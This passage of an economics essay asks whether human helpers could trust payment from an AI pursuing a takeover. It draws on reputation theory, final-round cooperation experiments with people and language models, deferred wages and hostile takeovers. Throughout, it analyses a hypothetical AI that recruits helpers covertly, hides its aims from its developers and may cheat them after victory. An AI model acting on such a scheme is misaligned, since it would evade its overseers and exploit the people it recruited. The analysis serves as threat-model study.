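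Some kinds of uncertainty about the players do not sustain cooperation. Kreps and colleagues report that both players defect in every round if the only uncertainty is whether one of them enjoys mutual cooperation, and the other is known not to. The player known not to enjoy it will defect at the end, and a player who enjoys only mutual cooperation gains nothing from cooperating alone. The helper's contract avoids this problem because an always-paying AI pays anyone who has done the work, and a helper who has finished the work can no longer cheat.

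There must also be some chance that the AI would pay even at a loss. In Pei's (2021) model, every type of seller gains by betraying a buyer's trust, though some gain less than others. The most reliable type has no better type to imitate, so it earns no more than it could if buyers knew its type. In a fixed sequence of ten helpers, an AI known to be one of several selfish types would cheat the tenth whichever type it was. Paying the ninth would then do nothing to win the tenth's trust, so the AI would cheat the ninth too, and so on back to the first.

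If Anyone Builds It argues that an AI probably won't value promise-keeping for its own sake. On its account, people keep promises even when it no longer benefits them because evolution could more easily instil a general distaste for cheating than a calculation about reputation, and nothing suggests that training would give an AI the same distaste. This is a good reason to doubt the tenth payment but a much weaker reason to doubt the first, because a helper with nine others still to come would refuse only if more than 98 per cent sure that the AI is selfish.

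Their other point is more serious. They accept that a weaker AI trained to talk like an honourable person might keep its deals, but they regard the more capable system it becomes as in effect a different person, whom the earlier promise may not bind. The reputation models assume that the payer's character stays fixed. If it doesn't, even the informative late payments reveal only the character of the system that made them, and a reward after victory would have to come from its successor.

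Reputation can keep the AI paying even if none of its helpers are fooled. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that a chain store's reputation can still deter rivals who all know its true character, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. Likewise, a helper who has privately learned that the AI is selfish can still expect it to pay, because it wants to look honest to the other helpers. Kreps and colleagues describe an extreme case in which one player tries to deceive the other knowing the attempt will fail, and the other plays along because doing so gives a higher payoff.

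### Helpers who can see one another's pay

In the sequence of ten, the AI's reputation matters because each helper learns how it treated the others. Ordinary employers are often in the same position. Kreps (1990) argued in *Corporate culture and economic theory* that the reputation belongs to the firm, which can outlast everyone who works there. In Itoh's (2016) account of the theory in *A Retrospective*, workers trust the employer to treat them fairly, and even an employer who will soon leave wants to preserve the firm's good name.

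The leaving employer cares about its reputation because it can sell the name. The study notes *Kreps (1990)* (2016) describe a seller who buys a firm's name, serves one customer and sells the name on. Honouring the customer's trust earns 1 and abusing it earns 2, but abuse makes the name worthless. The seller therefore behaves well if the name will sell for more than 1, the extra profit from abuse. Likewise, an employer who could save 6 by cheating a departing worker would pay if the name were worth more than 6 to the next owner. The notes add that the name has value only because people trust it. If everyone expected abuse, nobody would buy the name, and sellers would then abuse trust as expected.

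Overlapping careers have a similar effect. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that people with finite working lives cooperate more inside an organisation that goes on without end. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, describes the mechanism in Cremer's and Kreps's models: later generations can punish the present one if it behaves badly. This matters to a helper because the AI's last period with one person isn't its last with the others.

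Suppose a helper has a two in three chance, after each stage, of getting another. In the random-ending model, this helper only breaks even at a wage of 6, because the AI never pays for the final stage. Now suppose the AI has a 95 per cent chance of needing somebody for the next stage, whether this helper or another, and that nobody will work for it once it has cheated anyone. It must then pay the departing helper whenever it needs a successor. The helper still expects to work three stages, but now has a 95 per cent chance of being paid the 6 for each, so the expected gain rises from zero to 5.1. The helper's pay now depends on the chance that the AI will need anyone who would hear about a default, rather than the chance that it will need this particular helper.

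That last condition is hard to meet. Tirole points out that if nobody could observe a member's past behaviour, the member would have no incentive to protect the group's reputation. An AI that expects to gain 40 from its other helpers will pay a departing one 6 only if there is at least a 15 per cent chance that the others would find out about a missed payment and quit. An AI that keeps its helpers from knowing about one another, as a cautious conspirator would, removes much of its own reason to pay them.

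The others must also agree on what counts as a default. Itoh stresses that a reputation for fair dealing works only if people share an understanding of what the employer should have done, and Kreps sees corporate culture partly as a set of principles that provides this understanding. A payment of 6 after a finished stage needs no interpretation, but a promise of "a favoured position" after victory is so vague that an AI could give its helpers very little and still claim to have kept its word.

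Other AIs' conduct may also matter. In Tirole's model, people see an individual's record only imperfectly, so they judge partly by the group. After one burst of corruption, people are so suspicious of newcomers, even those with clean records, that honesty isn't worthwhile for the newcomers either, and the corruption persists. If people came to judge AIs as a group, an AI whose predecessors had cheated their helpers would gain less trust from each payment and so have less reason to make it.

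### Who is left to watch after a victory

The comparison with a firm fails if the AI wins complete control and can do without human labour, because it then stops needing all of its helpers at once. A firm still has to recruit after a worker retires. Itoh notes that Kreps's theory requires a long-lived firm. An AI might last far longer than any firm, but a worker's protection depends on how long the payer goes on needing people whom a default would drive away. A victorious AI also couldn't sell its good name, because no successor would need to hire helpers under it.

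The AI's need to recruit more helpers protects those who finish and get paid long before it wins, but not those still working when it wins. If victory is close, earlier helpers are at risk too. An AI that must decide whether to pay a wage of 6 before it knows whether it will need another helper defaults at once if it sees more than a 40 per cent chance of winning before the next stage. Kreps and Wilson found the same effect in a chain store that cares little about the future, which gives in to its first rival.

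Adding helpers increases the total an AI owes after victory but gives it no reason to pay. Suppose the AI has promised 1,000 to each of 500 people. It saves 500,000 by paying none of them, and none has any work left to withhold.

The AI might still have an audience if it took control one country at a time. An AI that controlled one country but needed collaborators in the next would have good reason to reward its first helpers publicly. Those helpers could then receive what looked like a terminal reward while the AI was still recruiting. Helpers in the last country would lack this protection, which would put them in the tenth helper's position.

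Foreign governments that the AI had not yet defeated could also be watching, but this would matter only if they cared about what they saw. European colonial powers broke treaties with Native Americans while still dealing with one another, and *If Anyone Builds It* observes that the damage to their reputations evidently didn't stop them. These powers had no spotless record to lose, and the tribes could no longer retaliate. It also acknowledges that some European factions mostly kept their agreements, and that many rulers have rewarded foreign supporters generously. Still, a government that saw an AI betray its human agents might conclude only that the AI betrays the weak, which predicts little about how it would treat a state that could hurt it.

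Rival AIs are the audience most likely to still matter after humans lose power, but they may have better evidence of an AI's trustworthiness than how it treated its helpers. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed a program called FairBot that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even when their code differs. Two superintelligences that could examine each other's reasoning like this wouldn't need to know how either had treated its human helpers. An AI might then keep every promise to parties that can tell whether it will, and break its promises to people, who can't.

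How the AI treated its human helpers would matter more to rivals that could not inspect it, and perhaps also to less powerful AIs working for it on similar promises. These AIs might expect the same treatment, especially if their promises had the same wording and came from the same system. But this would give the AI a reason to pay the humans only if it still needed the other AIs' work after winning, and if they saw themselves as being in the same position as the humans.

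Suppose a helper roughly estimates a 30 per cent chance that some power the AI needs survives its victory, a 50 per cent chance that this power learns of a default, and a 20 per cent chance that it would care enough to leave the AI worse off for defaulting. Together these give a 3 per cent chance that concern for its reputation would make the AI pay. If the AI also has only a 10 per cent chance of winning, reputation makes its promise of 1,000 worth 3, which is less than the cost of a single stage of work. The promise is worth more only if the AI might pay even without this pressure.

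## What people and language models do as the end approaches

When both sides know which stage is the last, backward induction predicts that nobody cooperates at any stage. The reputation models predict reliable payment early on and a growing risk of non-payment near the end. Researchers have compared such predictions with real behaviour since 1950, when Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood had two people play the prisoner's dilemma and saw more cooperation than the theory allows. They now test language models on the same games. In a long enough game of known length, people usually cooperate for much of it and defect near the end. Language models vary too much for a single description to fit them all.

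### People learn to defect sooner, but slowly

Experimenters usually have people play a whole game with one partner and then start again with another, so that they gain experience. If people learn to reason backward, they should defect earlier with practice. Early studies disagreed about whether they do. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that the point after which both players defected moved earlier with experience. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the first defection moved later. They mainly wanted to test the reputation theory of Kreps and colleagues. They controlled whether players could build a reputation and influenced players' beliefs about how likely an opponent was to be irrational or altruistic, and they reported strong support for the theory.

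To explain the disagreement, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) began *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* by reanalysing the raw data from five earlier experiments, with 340 subjects and games of two to ten rounds. Hardly anyone cooperated in the first round of two-round games, and few did in four-round games. In games of eight or ten rounds, first-round cooperation rose as subjects gained experience. In most of the experiments, last-round cooperation was close to zero or soon fell to a low level, however long the game was.

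They then ran their own experiment with undergraduates at New York University, who knew the length of every game. Each student played 20 or 30 games, with a randomly chosen partner each time, and earned between $12 and $35. The games lasted four or eight rounds and had either easy or difficult payoffs. On a scale where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0, betraying a cooperator paid 2 in the easy version and 3.5 in the difficult one, while being betrayed paid −1.42 and −2.83.

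Cooperation lasted best in the easy eight-round game. As the students played more games, first-round cooperation rose to almost 90 per cent and stayed there, while last-round cooperation fell steadily. Cooperation in the second-to-last round rose briefly and then fell, and in the round before that it rose for longer before falling. The decline spread back from the end, as the theory describes, but very slowly. Cooperation held for about six rounds in the students' first eight-round games and for four or five in their last games, and after 30 games the decline still had not reached the first round.

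Most students came to follow a threshold rule: cooperate as long as the partner does until some chosen round, then defect from then on. This explains the contradictory earlier findings. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, so some of their defections come very early. As they settle on a threshold, these stray defections disappear and the average first defection comes later. Meanwhile the thresholds move earlier, because the best reply to a partner who will defect from round five is to defect from round four. An experiment could show either trend, depending on which effect was faster. Embrey and colleagues simulated much longer practice and found that cooperation kept declining, though a fair amount could survive for a very long time where the payoffs favoured it.

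A person who accepts an AI's offer probably does so once, without thirty practice runs, and so resembles the beginners in these experiments. The AI might be more like an experienced player, especially if it has hired many people before.

### Why a longer contract attracts more cooperation

People cooperate more in longer games, as Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace also found in 2012. A common explanation is that few people reason backward through many steps, or expect their partners to. Embrey and colleagues proposed another explanation, which is that each extra round adds to what two cooperators can earn, while a player who stops cooperating after one betrayal can still be betrayed only once.

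They measured this by comparing two plans, cooperating until betrayed and always defecting. The measure is how likely the partner must be to follow the cooperative plan before it does as well as always defecting. For a game of *H* rounds, where a player gains an extra *g* by betraying a cooperator and loses *l* by being betrayed, the answer is

*l* / (*H* − 1 + *l* − *g*)

| Payoffs | Rounds | Chance needed that the partner cooperates conditionally | Cooperation in the first round |
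|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 85% | Fell with experience |
| Easy | 4 | 41% | Mostly 40 to 60%, no trend |
| Difficult | 8 | 39% | Mostly 40 to 60%, no trend |
| Easy | 8 | 19% | Rose to almost 90% |

The two middle rows test whether a game's length matters apart from its effect on what cooperation is worth. The eight-round game requires twice as many steps of backward reasoning as the four-round game, but the chance needed is almost the same, and first-round cooperation was statistically indistinguishable between them. Between four and eight rounds, then, length mattered only through that effect.

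The same calculation applies to the helper. Suppose that the AI either always pays or never pays, and that the helper quits after one missed payment. For a single stage the helper needs the usual two in three chance of payment. In the five-stage contract the helper risks 4 to gain 10, so a 29 per cent chance is enough, and with ten stages 17 per cent is enough. These figures are cautious, because an AI that paid for a while before cheating would do less damage than one that never paid. A helper can therefore reasonably start work under a long contract even when both sides know its length, but the length does nothing to protect the final payment.

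### How many people pay at the end

Thirty games might be too few to see where the decline stops. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao et al., 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty consecutive weekdays. The typical first defection moved to earlier rounds for several days, as in other experiments, but stopped moving after about a week. About 40 per cent of the players, termed resilient cooperators, did not start defecting earlier and earlier.

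This is encouraging for the middle of a contract but less so for the end, because a player can resist the slide and still defect in the tenth round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) puts the usual human rate of last-round cooperation at between 10 and 20 per cent. A helper who saw a 20 per cent chance of receiving the last instalment would need a wage of 20 for that stage, twice what the work is worth to the AI. Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments that tried to separate the possible reasons for the last-round drop. Both found that people had been cooperating mainly for strategic reasons, so most of their motive disappeared when they had nothing left to gain from their partner.

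The trust game is a closer match for the last payment, because one side has already done its part when the other decides. The first player sends some money, the experimenter triples it, and the second player chooses how much to return. A purely selfish second player returns nothing. According to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites, people send about half of what they have and get back about 37 per cent of the tripled sum. Each dollar sent therefore brings back about $1.11, so the sender roughly breaks even. If an AI that had gained 10 from the final stage shared it in the same proportion, the helper would receive 3.7, slightly less than the 4 the work cost.

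Both figures come from ordinary people, many of whom have some sense of fairness toward strangers. They are not evidence that an AI would behave the same way, so its conduct has to be measured separately.

### Language models that know which round is last

Affonso tested 25 language models from seven developers on 38 standard games. Ten of these were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games in which players contribute to a shared pot. The prompts gave the rules, the complete history of play and the total number of rounds, usually ten. They labelled the options with neutral letters so that words such as "cooperate" would not influence the answer. The table gives the share of cooperative choices for some of the models.

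| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 76% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 74% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 66% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 41% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 57% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

An AI that behaved like Gemini 3 Pro would often pay the helper for the first four stages but never for the fifth. One that behaved like GPT-5 Nano would almost never pay for any stage. One that behaved like Claude Opus 4.6 would make the final payment 57 per cent of the time, but at a wage of 6 the helper needs a two-in-three chance of being paid. At a wage just above 7, a 57 per cent chance would be enough.

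These percentages are rough. Nine of the most advanced models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against scripted opponents, which ranged from always cooperating to always defecting, with one trial for each combination of game and script. The rates also pool all ten cooperation games, so they don't describe the prisoner's dilemma alone. One supplementary note gives as few as seven ten-round games for each advanced model, while a table lists 72 for Opus 4.6. The percentages fit the larger number, since 57 per cent would be 41 of 72 games.

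The mix of opponents matters most in interpreting the final round. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after an opponent had cooperated and under 5 per cent of the time after a defection. Its opponents had cooperated in only about 72 per cent of the preceding rounds, so much of its defection was retaliation. A helper who has finished the work is in the position of a partner who has just cooperated. Opus 4.6's last-round cooperation rate toward such partners could be well above the overall 57 per cent, but the round-by-round figures don't separate them from the rest.

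Affonso suggests that the newer Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their written reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten. The paper also concedes that the models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to these choices. The difference matters to a helper, because an AI that valued fairness might pay a large reward after it had won, but one that had merely not worked through the final round might do that reasoning later, when more was at stake, and decide not to pay.

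Affonso proposes the reputation model for Gemini 3 Pro, but it fits loosely. A selfish player in that model starts to cheat before the last round, whereas Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed between 54 and 66 per cent from the third round to the ninth, then fell to zero in the tenth. This looks more like the threshold rule that the students learned, with the threshold set at round ten. Over the first nine rounds, such a player would be hard to tell from Opus 4.6, which also cooperated in a little over half of its ninth rounds.

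### The same developer, the next version

Cooperation also changed greatly between versions. Across the ten games, cooperation by OpenAI's mini models fell from 50 per cent (GPT-4o Mini) to 39 per cent (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6 per cent (GPT-5 Mini), while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8 per cent (Gemini 2.0) to 57 per cent (Gemini 3). Affonso describes these as opposite trends, but neither is steady. Cooperation rose from 23 per cent in GPT-5.3 to 48 per cent in GPT-5.4, and fell from 56 per cent in Gemini 3 Pro to 36 per cent in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

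An average cooperation rate can also hide a drop in the final round, which matters most to a helper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated at almost the same overall rate, 69 and 71 per cent. In the tenth and final round, however, Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 59 per cent of the time. Each figure rests on about ninety games, so the gap is probably too large to be chance. GPT-4.1's overall rate was above 50 per cent, which looks respectable only if one ignores the tenth round.

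### Hidden and random endings

Pechon-Elkins and Chun had seven models play 400 games of 15 rounds each, without telling them how long the games would last. The models could exchange messages during play. They cooperated in about 95 per cent of valid answers in the first two rounds and in 90 per cent over the last five, with no sudden drop at the end.

The uncorrected data had shown a decline to 76 per cent. Some models, chiefly Kimi K2, had used up their text allowance on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software recorded each empty answer as a defection. Such answers made up 78 per cent of Kimi K2's moves. Anyone using these experiments to judge how a model behaves near the end should check that the model made the recorded choices.

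Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, compared games with known endings to games with random ones. They took human results from a 2005 experiment by the economist Pedro Dal Bó and gave six language models the same game with closely matched instructions. Some games had a stated length of one, two or four rounds. Others continued after each round with a stated probability, chosen to give the same average lengths.

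| Ending | People who cooperated | Language models that cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Known, one round | 10% | 16% |
| Known, two rounds | 10% | 21% |
| Known, four rounds | 21% | 24% |
| Random, no chance of another round | 9% | 33% |
| Random, 50% chance of another round | 27% | 38% |
| Random, 75% chance of another round | 38% | 38% |

People cooperated more when the end was uncertain, and even more when another round was likelier, much as the theory predicts. With these payoffs, two players who punish any betrayal for good can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 54 per cent, so raising it from 50 to 75 per cent should increase cooperation. None of the six models cooperated noticeably more at 75 per cent than at 50.

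The models' cooperation depended on how the prompt described the ending. They cooperated twice as often in a one-round game when the prompt described it in terms of continuation, with no chance of a second round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated every time in that version and in 37.5 per cent of the plain one-round games. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning a future prompts a model to cooperate whether or not there is one. In the longest games, average cooperation was higher under a random ending than under a known one because of the two Claude models, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated less.

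A helper who carefully estimated *p*, the chance of another stage, would have learned little about what these six models were going to do.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports that models adjusted to the chance that a match would end. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and, in one case, Anthropic played against scripted strategies and one another. They told each model the chance that the match would end after each round, which was 10, 25 or 75 per cent. In nearly 32,000 written explanations, the models often discussed how long the match might last and what sort of opponent they had. Google's Gemini models adapted their play to the conditions and exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even where this badly hurt their scores.

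A language model can mention the horizon without reasoning well about it. One Gemini model justified a defection partly by noting that the match had a 25 per cent chance of ending. But with those payoffs, cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent, and here it was 75 per cent. The opponent's two earlier defections were a much better reason to defect.

Stronger reasoning sometimes brings models closer to backward induction. In Zheng and colleagues' games with a known ending, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, cooperated in about 3 per cent of choices or fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also using extended reasoning, cooperated in 25 to 41 per cent. Affonso found that extended reasoning improved scores in games that reward thinking several steps ahead, including the centipede, for all three pairs of models he compared, but made almost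 no difference to how often Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated. A helper therefore can't assume that a more capable AI is either more or less likely to make the last payment.

### From points in a game to a promised reward

The stakes in all these experiments are tiny. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up two points by cooperating with a cooperative partner in the last round of a standard prisoner's dilemma. To keep a promise of 1,000 after victory, an AI would have to give up something it could use, when it may have found other uses for everything. Affonso cites work showing that models' cooperation changes with the stakes, and says that transfer to ordinary conversation with real economic stakes still needs to be tested.

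The prompts also clearly present the models with a game. Replacing the word "cooperate" with a neutral letter still leaves a list of payoffs familiar from textbooks. Pechon-Elkins and Chun showed how much wording alone can matter in a separate bluffing game. GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 8 per cent of cases under the original description and in about two thirds under a formal or bare one, while Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed in about 59 per cent under all three. A helper's message asking for overdue money looks nothing like any of these prompts, so a rate measured under one of them is a poor predictor of how a model would reply.

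Even the tenth round of a test is not fully a last period, because the model's developers and the public can read the results. An AI that wanted people to trust it would have reason to cooperate in that round, just as a selfish AI has reason to pay its early helpers. Its cooperation would then be weak evidence of what it would do once nobody's opinion mattered. Defection in a test is not strong evidence of bad faith either. Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to maximise their score, and a model that defects in a final round under such an instruction is following its instructions.

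A better test would follow the order of events in the helper's contract. The model would receive finished work, control something valuable it had promised in return, and have no further use for the worker. The trust games come closest, but the index Affonso reports for them measures how willing a model is to send money first, which is the helper's role in the contract.

Such a test would still apply only to the version tested. In a contract lasting several months, the helper might receive four payments from one version and depend on its successor for the fifth. The two Sonnet models show that a successor can have the same average record but behave very differently in the final round. That change happened to favour the partner, but the helper could not have known in advance that it would.

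## How employment contracts handle the last period

Economists have studied the last period of employment for decades, mostly focusing on how workers behave. Someone about to leave a job has little to lose by slacking, because the worst an employer can usually do is dismiss them. The standard remedy is to hold back part of the pay until the end. This gives the worker a reason to behave well, but the employer then owes money to someone whose work it will soon no longer need, which is also the position of an AI that owes its helpers.

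### What a departing worker has to lose

Suppose that slacking off for a month is worth 1 to a worker, and that the employer catches one slacker in four. The worker expects to gain from slacking unless they would lose at least 4 by getting caught. In general, the worker needs a stake in the job of at least *v*/*q*, where *v* is the gain from slacking and *q* is the chance of getting caught. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, call this stake, which the worker forfeits on dismissal, a trust fund. A job that pays the going rate at the end of each day creates no stake, because a dismissed worker can earn the same elsewhere. For an AI's helper, slacking might mean doing the final job carelessly or talking to the police.

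Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed a bond to stop police officers and other enforcers from taking bribes. The officer pays a fee on joining, earns the interest on it as extra salary, and gets the fee back as a pension after an honest career. In the example, a worker who hands over 4 at the start and expects it back on the last day has 4 at stake throughout, including on that day.

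Akerlof and Katz note that employers rarely ask for such bonds. One difficulty is that the worker must trust the employer to return the money.

### Wages that rise with time

Edward Lazear showed in *Why Is There Mandatory Retirement?* (1979) that a rising wage can serve much the same purpose as a bond. The employer pays workers less than their output is worth when they are new and more when they are senior. Burkhauser and Quinn explain that total wages over the whole job must match the total value of the work, but the two need not match in any single year. For example, a worker who produces 10 a year for five years must earn 50 in total, but can earn less than 10 in the early years and more in the later ones.

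| Year | Output | Wage | What the employer owes the worker at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | 0 |

If the worker could earn 10 a year elsewhere, the last column also shows how much the worker would lose if dismissed at the end of each year. A worker who needs a stake of 4 to stay honest will work properly in years two, three and four. During year five the stake falls to zero as the employer pays out the last 4. The employer can prevent this by paying 10 over the year and the other 4 as a lump sum on the last day.

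The first year is harder to fix, because the employer does not yet owe the worker enough. Akerlof and Katz prove that, for this reason, deferred pay cannot fully replace a bond, and that an employer often does better to pay a premium. In their basic model, a slacking worker produces nothing. An employer that pays a single sum of 50 at the end gets no work for about the first five months, until the worker's claim has grown to 4, so each year of work costs it 10.87. If it pays 54, the worker has a stake of 4 from the first day, and each of the five years costs 10.80. Either way, the work must be worth more to the employer than the 10 a year the worker could earn elsewhere.

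They also point out that an employer can start newcomers in jobs that are easy to check and move them to more responsible ones once it owes them enough in unpaid wages. An AI could do the same with its helpers, giving the most sensitive tasks to the people it owes the most.

A rising wage also needs an end date. In a sixth year at 14, the worker would cost the employer 4 more than the work was worth and would be happy to stay. Lazear used this problem to explain compulsory retirement, which fixes in advance the date by which the employer will have repaid its debt. The evidence for his explanation is mixed. *A Test of Lazear's Mandatory Retirement Model*, by Stern and Todd, observes that firms with pension plans also tended to have compulsory retirement, which fits the theory, but its estimates of when men retired contradicted one of the theory's important predictions.

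The United States banned compulsory retirement for most workers in 1986. Balan argues that the ban and other changes made these long implicit contracts rarer, or ended them. A Cato Institute article argues the opposite, that laws against age discrimination stop employers from dismissing workers early and so make workers more willing to accept such contracts. The two arguments concern different risks, since the ban exposes the employer to paying 14 indefinitely, while the discrimination laws protect the worker from dismissal after year three.

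### When dismissal tempts the employer most

Dismissing the worker after year three saves the employer 6, because it avoids paying 26 for work worth 20. Dismissal after year two also saves 6, and dismissal after year one or year four saves 4. An employer that prefers money sooner is most tempted after year three, when the overpayments are about to begin. The worker would see no warning in that year's accounts, because the wage of 10 equals the output.

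If nothing restrains the employer, workers won't accept the schedule. A worker who expects to lose the job after year three would earn 6, 8 and 10 instead of 10 a year elsewhere, and so would turn the job down. The employer can then offer only a flat wage of 10, which brings back the worker's own last-period problem.

Severance pay can remove the employer's temptation, because dismissing a worker would save nothing if the employer had to pay exactly what it owed. Lazear's *Pensions as Severance Pay* interpreted American company pensions this way. Many were worth more to workers who retired early, as though the employer were paying senior staff to leave. The debt in the table similarly falls from 6 to 4 to 0 as retirement approaches. Lazear found that severance pay does not always lead people to leave at the most efficient time, but a well-chosen amount almost always helps.

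Akerlof and Katz leave employer dishonesty out of their model by assuming that firms dismiss only workers they have caught slacking. In a footnote, they consider a firm that can hide what it knows. Its best strategy is to say nothing when it catches a worker, keep the person working, and dismiss them just before the whole deferred sum falls due at retirement. They note that this fails if the worker knows they have been caught, and that it could bring a lawsuit in some American states and break dismissal rules in many European countries. A helper would have no such rules to rely on. An AI that kept a complete record of a helper's work could probably find a lapse to use as an excuse for withholding the final payment.

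Suppose the AI in the running example offered a rising schedule of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for the five stages, which still totals 30, instead of 6 each time. Measured against the flat wage, the AI's debt to the helper after each stage is again 4, 6, 6, 4 and 0. The rising schedule benefits the AI because a helper who quit just before stage five would lose 6, compared with 2 under the flat wage. But if the AI withholds the last payment, it keeps 10 instead of 6, and the helper only breaks even instead of finishing 4 ahead. Rising instalments move money into the payment that the AI has least reason to make, though they may look like a reward for loyalty.

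In *Deferred Compensation and Gift Exchange*, Huck, Seltzer and Wallace (2004) tested whether people work for deferred wages, using a laboratory game in which some subjects played firms and others played workers. In about 70 per cent of cases, workers chose the effort that was best for them given the wages on offer, and they responded strongly to wages promised for later periods. Firms that at first hesitated to defer pay learned that it was profitable. Huck and colleagues predicted that firms would pay nothing in the first of the game's three periods, when the worker was productive, and a positive wage in the third, when the worker produced nothing. A selfish firm would pay that third wage only if something bound it to do so.

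The version published later, *Deferred Compensation in Multiperiod Labor Contracts* (Huck, Seltzer and Wallace, 2011), compared firms that could bind themselves to a wage schedule with firms that could not, and with wages set by a computer. Comparing the first two shows how much of the effect depends on the firm being bound. An AI that nobody can hold to its schedule is like the unbound firm, so the 70 per cent result is weak support for its offer. That result measures how workers respond to promised wages, not how often an unbound firm would pay.

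### When somebody else inherits the debt

Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, argued that firms keep many unwritten promises because their managers are loyal to staff. Shareholders benefit from having such managers, because staff who trust the firm's promises will accept low pay early on or learn skills that are useless elsewhere. Managers tend to become loyal after spending 20 or 30 years rising through a company with its staff's help. If the old promises become expensive, these managers keep them even though shareholders would gain by breaking them. A hostile takeover, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, removes these managers, and the buyer never made the promises.

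On this account, workers can judge their managers correctly and still lose what they were owed. A helper runs the same risk if a later version of the AI, or whoever has gained control of it, decides whether to pay. Shleifer and Summers also thought that loyalty is hard to fake for a whole career, writing, "There are no lifetime moles." That may be true of chief executives, but it is much less safe to assume of an AI that is already hiding its aims from its developers.

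Shleifer and Summers's main case is Carl Icahn's takeover of Trans World Airlines in 1985. They estimate that he paid a premium of $300 million to $400 million over what the shares had been worth before he began buying. Pilots, who had cost an average of $90,000 a year each, accepted cuts of about 30 per cent, and machinists accepted 15 per cent. Within three months he had replaced around 2,500 of the 6,000 flight attendants with recruits who cost about half as much. Shleifer and Summers estimate the savings at $200 million a year or more, worth $800 million at a cautious discount rate. After subtracting the shares and profit rights that employees received, they estimate that the staff lost $600 million, at least one and a half times the premium.

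This shows that a new owner can take a great deal from existing staff. It is weaker evidence of broken promises, partly because regulation had shaped the airline's wages. They acknowledge that the old managers were fighting mainly for their own jobs, and they suspect that the airline became more efficient. In a published comment, Bengt Holmstrom called the case compelling but thin evidence for a general claim.

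Gokhale, Groshen and Neumark (1992), in *Do Hostile Takeovers Reduce Extramarginal Wage Payments?*, looked for the effect in a salary survey of 133 employers in Cleveland, Cincinnati and Pittsburgh between 1980 and 1991. Seven of the employers went through hostile takeovers. *Extramarginal* wages are those above the value of the worker's current output, like the 12 and 14 in the example. The study used steep pay ladders and large numbers of senior staff as signs of such wages.

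These signs did not reliably predict which firms buyers would target. A firm with a markedly stronger combination of steep pay and senior staff had an estimated 12 per cent probability of a hostile takeover instead of 10 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing firms before and after takeovers revealed more. The share of staff in senior positions fell after hostile takeovers but rose after friendly mergers. The combined measure of steep pay and senior staff also fell after hostile takeovers, a statistically significant result, though only at the 10 per cent level in the simplest test. The journal version, Gokhale and colleagues (1995), reports both fewer senior workers and flatter pay ladders in firms with older staff.

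The before-and-after comparison covers only six takeovers, so it is weak evidence. It may understate the damage, since firms that had sacked many senior people could have dropped out of the voluntary survey. Still, the pattern is what one would expect, given the table, from a buyer who felt no obligation to repay the old debts.

A new owner may also avoid the usual penalty for breaking a promise. David Neumark and Steven Sharpe, who tested the takeover argument in *Hostile Takeovers and Expropriation of Extramarginal Wages*, suggest that breaking a predecessor's promises may not damage the buyer's own reputation, especially if it soon sells the company. They found only weak signs that buyers targeted firms with high deferred wages, but the reasoning applies readily to AI. A new system could refuse to pay its predecessor's helpers and tell its own recruits, perhaps truthfully, that it had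 never cheated anyone it hired.

### Money the employer cannot take back

Gokhale and colleagues also interviewed personnel officers at five of the seven companies that had gone through hostile takeovers. All five reported large cuts, mostly in middle management. Many of the departing staff took early retirement or severance based on length of service, and three companies dismissed substantial numbers. Several officers said pension plans were the hardest thing to redesign, so the new owners usually left them alone. The owners could much more easily deny staff the senior jobs they had expected but had not been promised in writing.

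In the United States, pensions are harder to take back because the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 requires private employers that promise a set pension to put money aside for it in a separate trust. The act also created a federal insurer that pays pensions, up to a limit, when a plan fails. Workers therefore depend much less on whether the employer will want to pay in thirty years, because much of the money is already in the trust.

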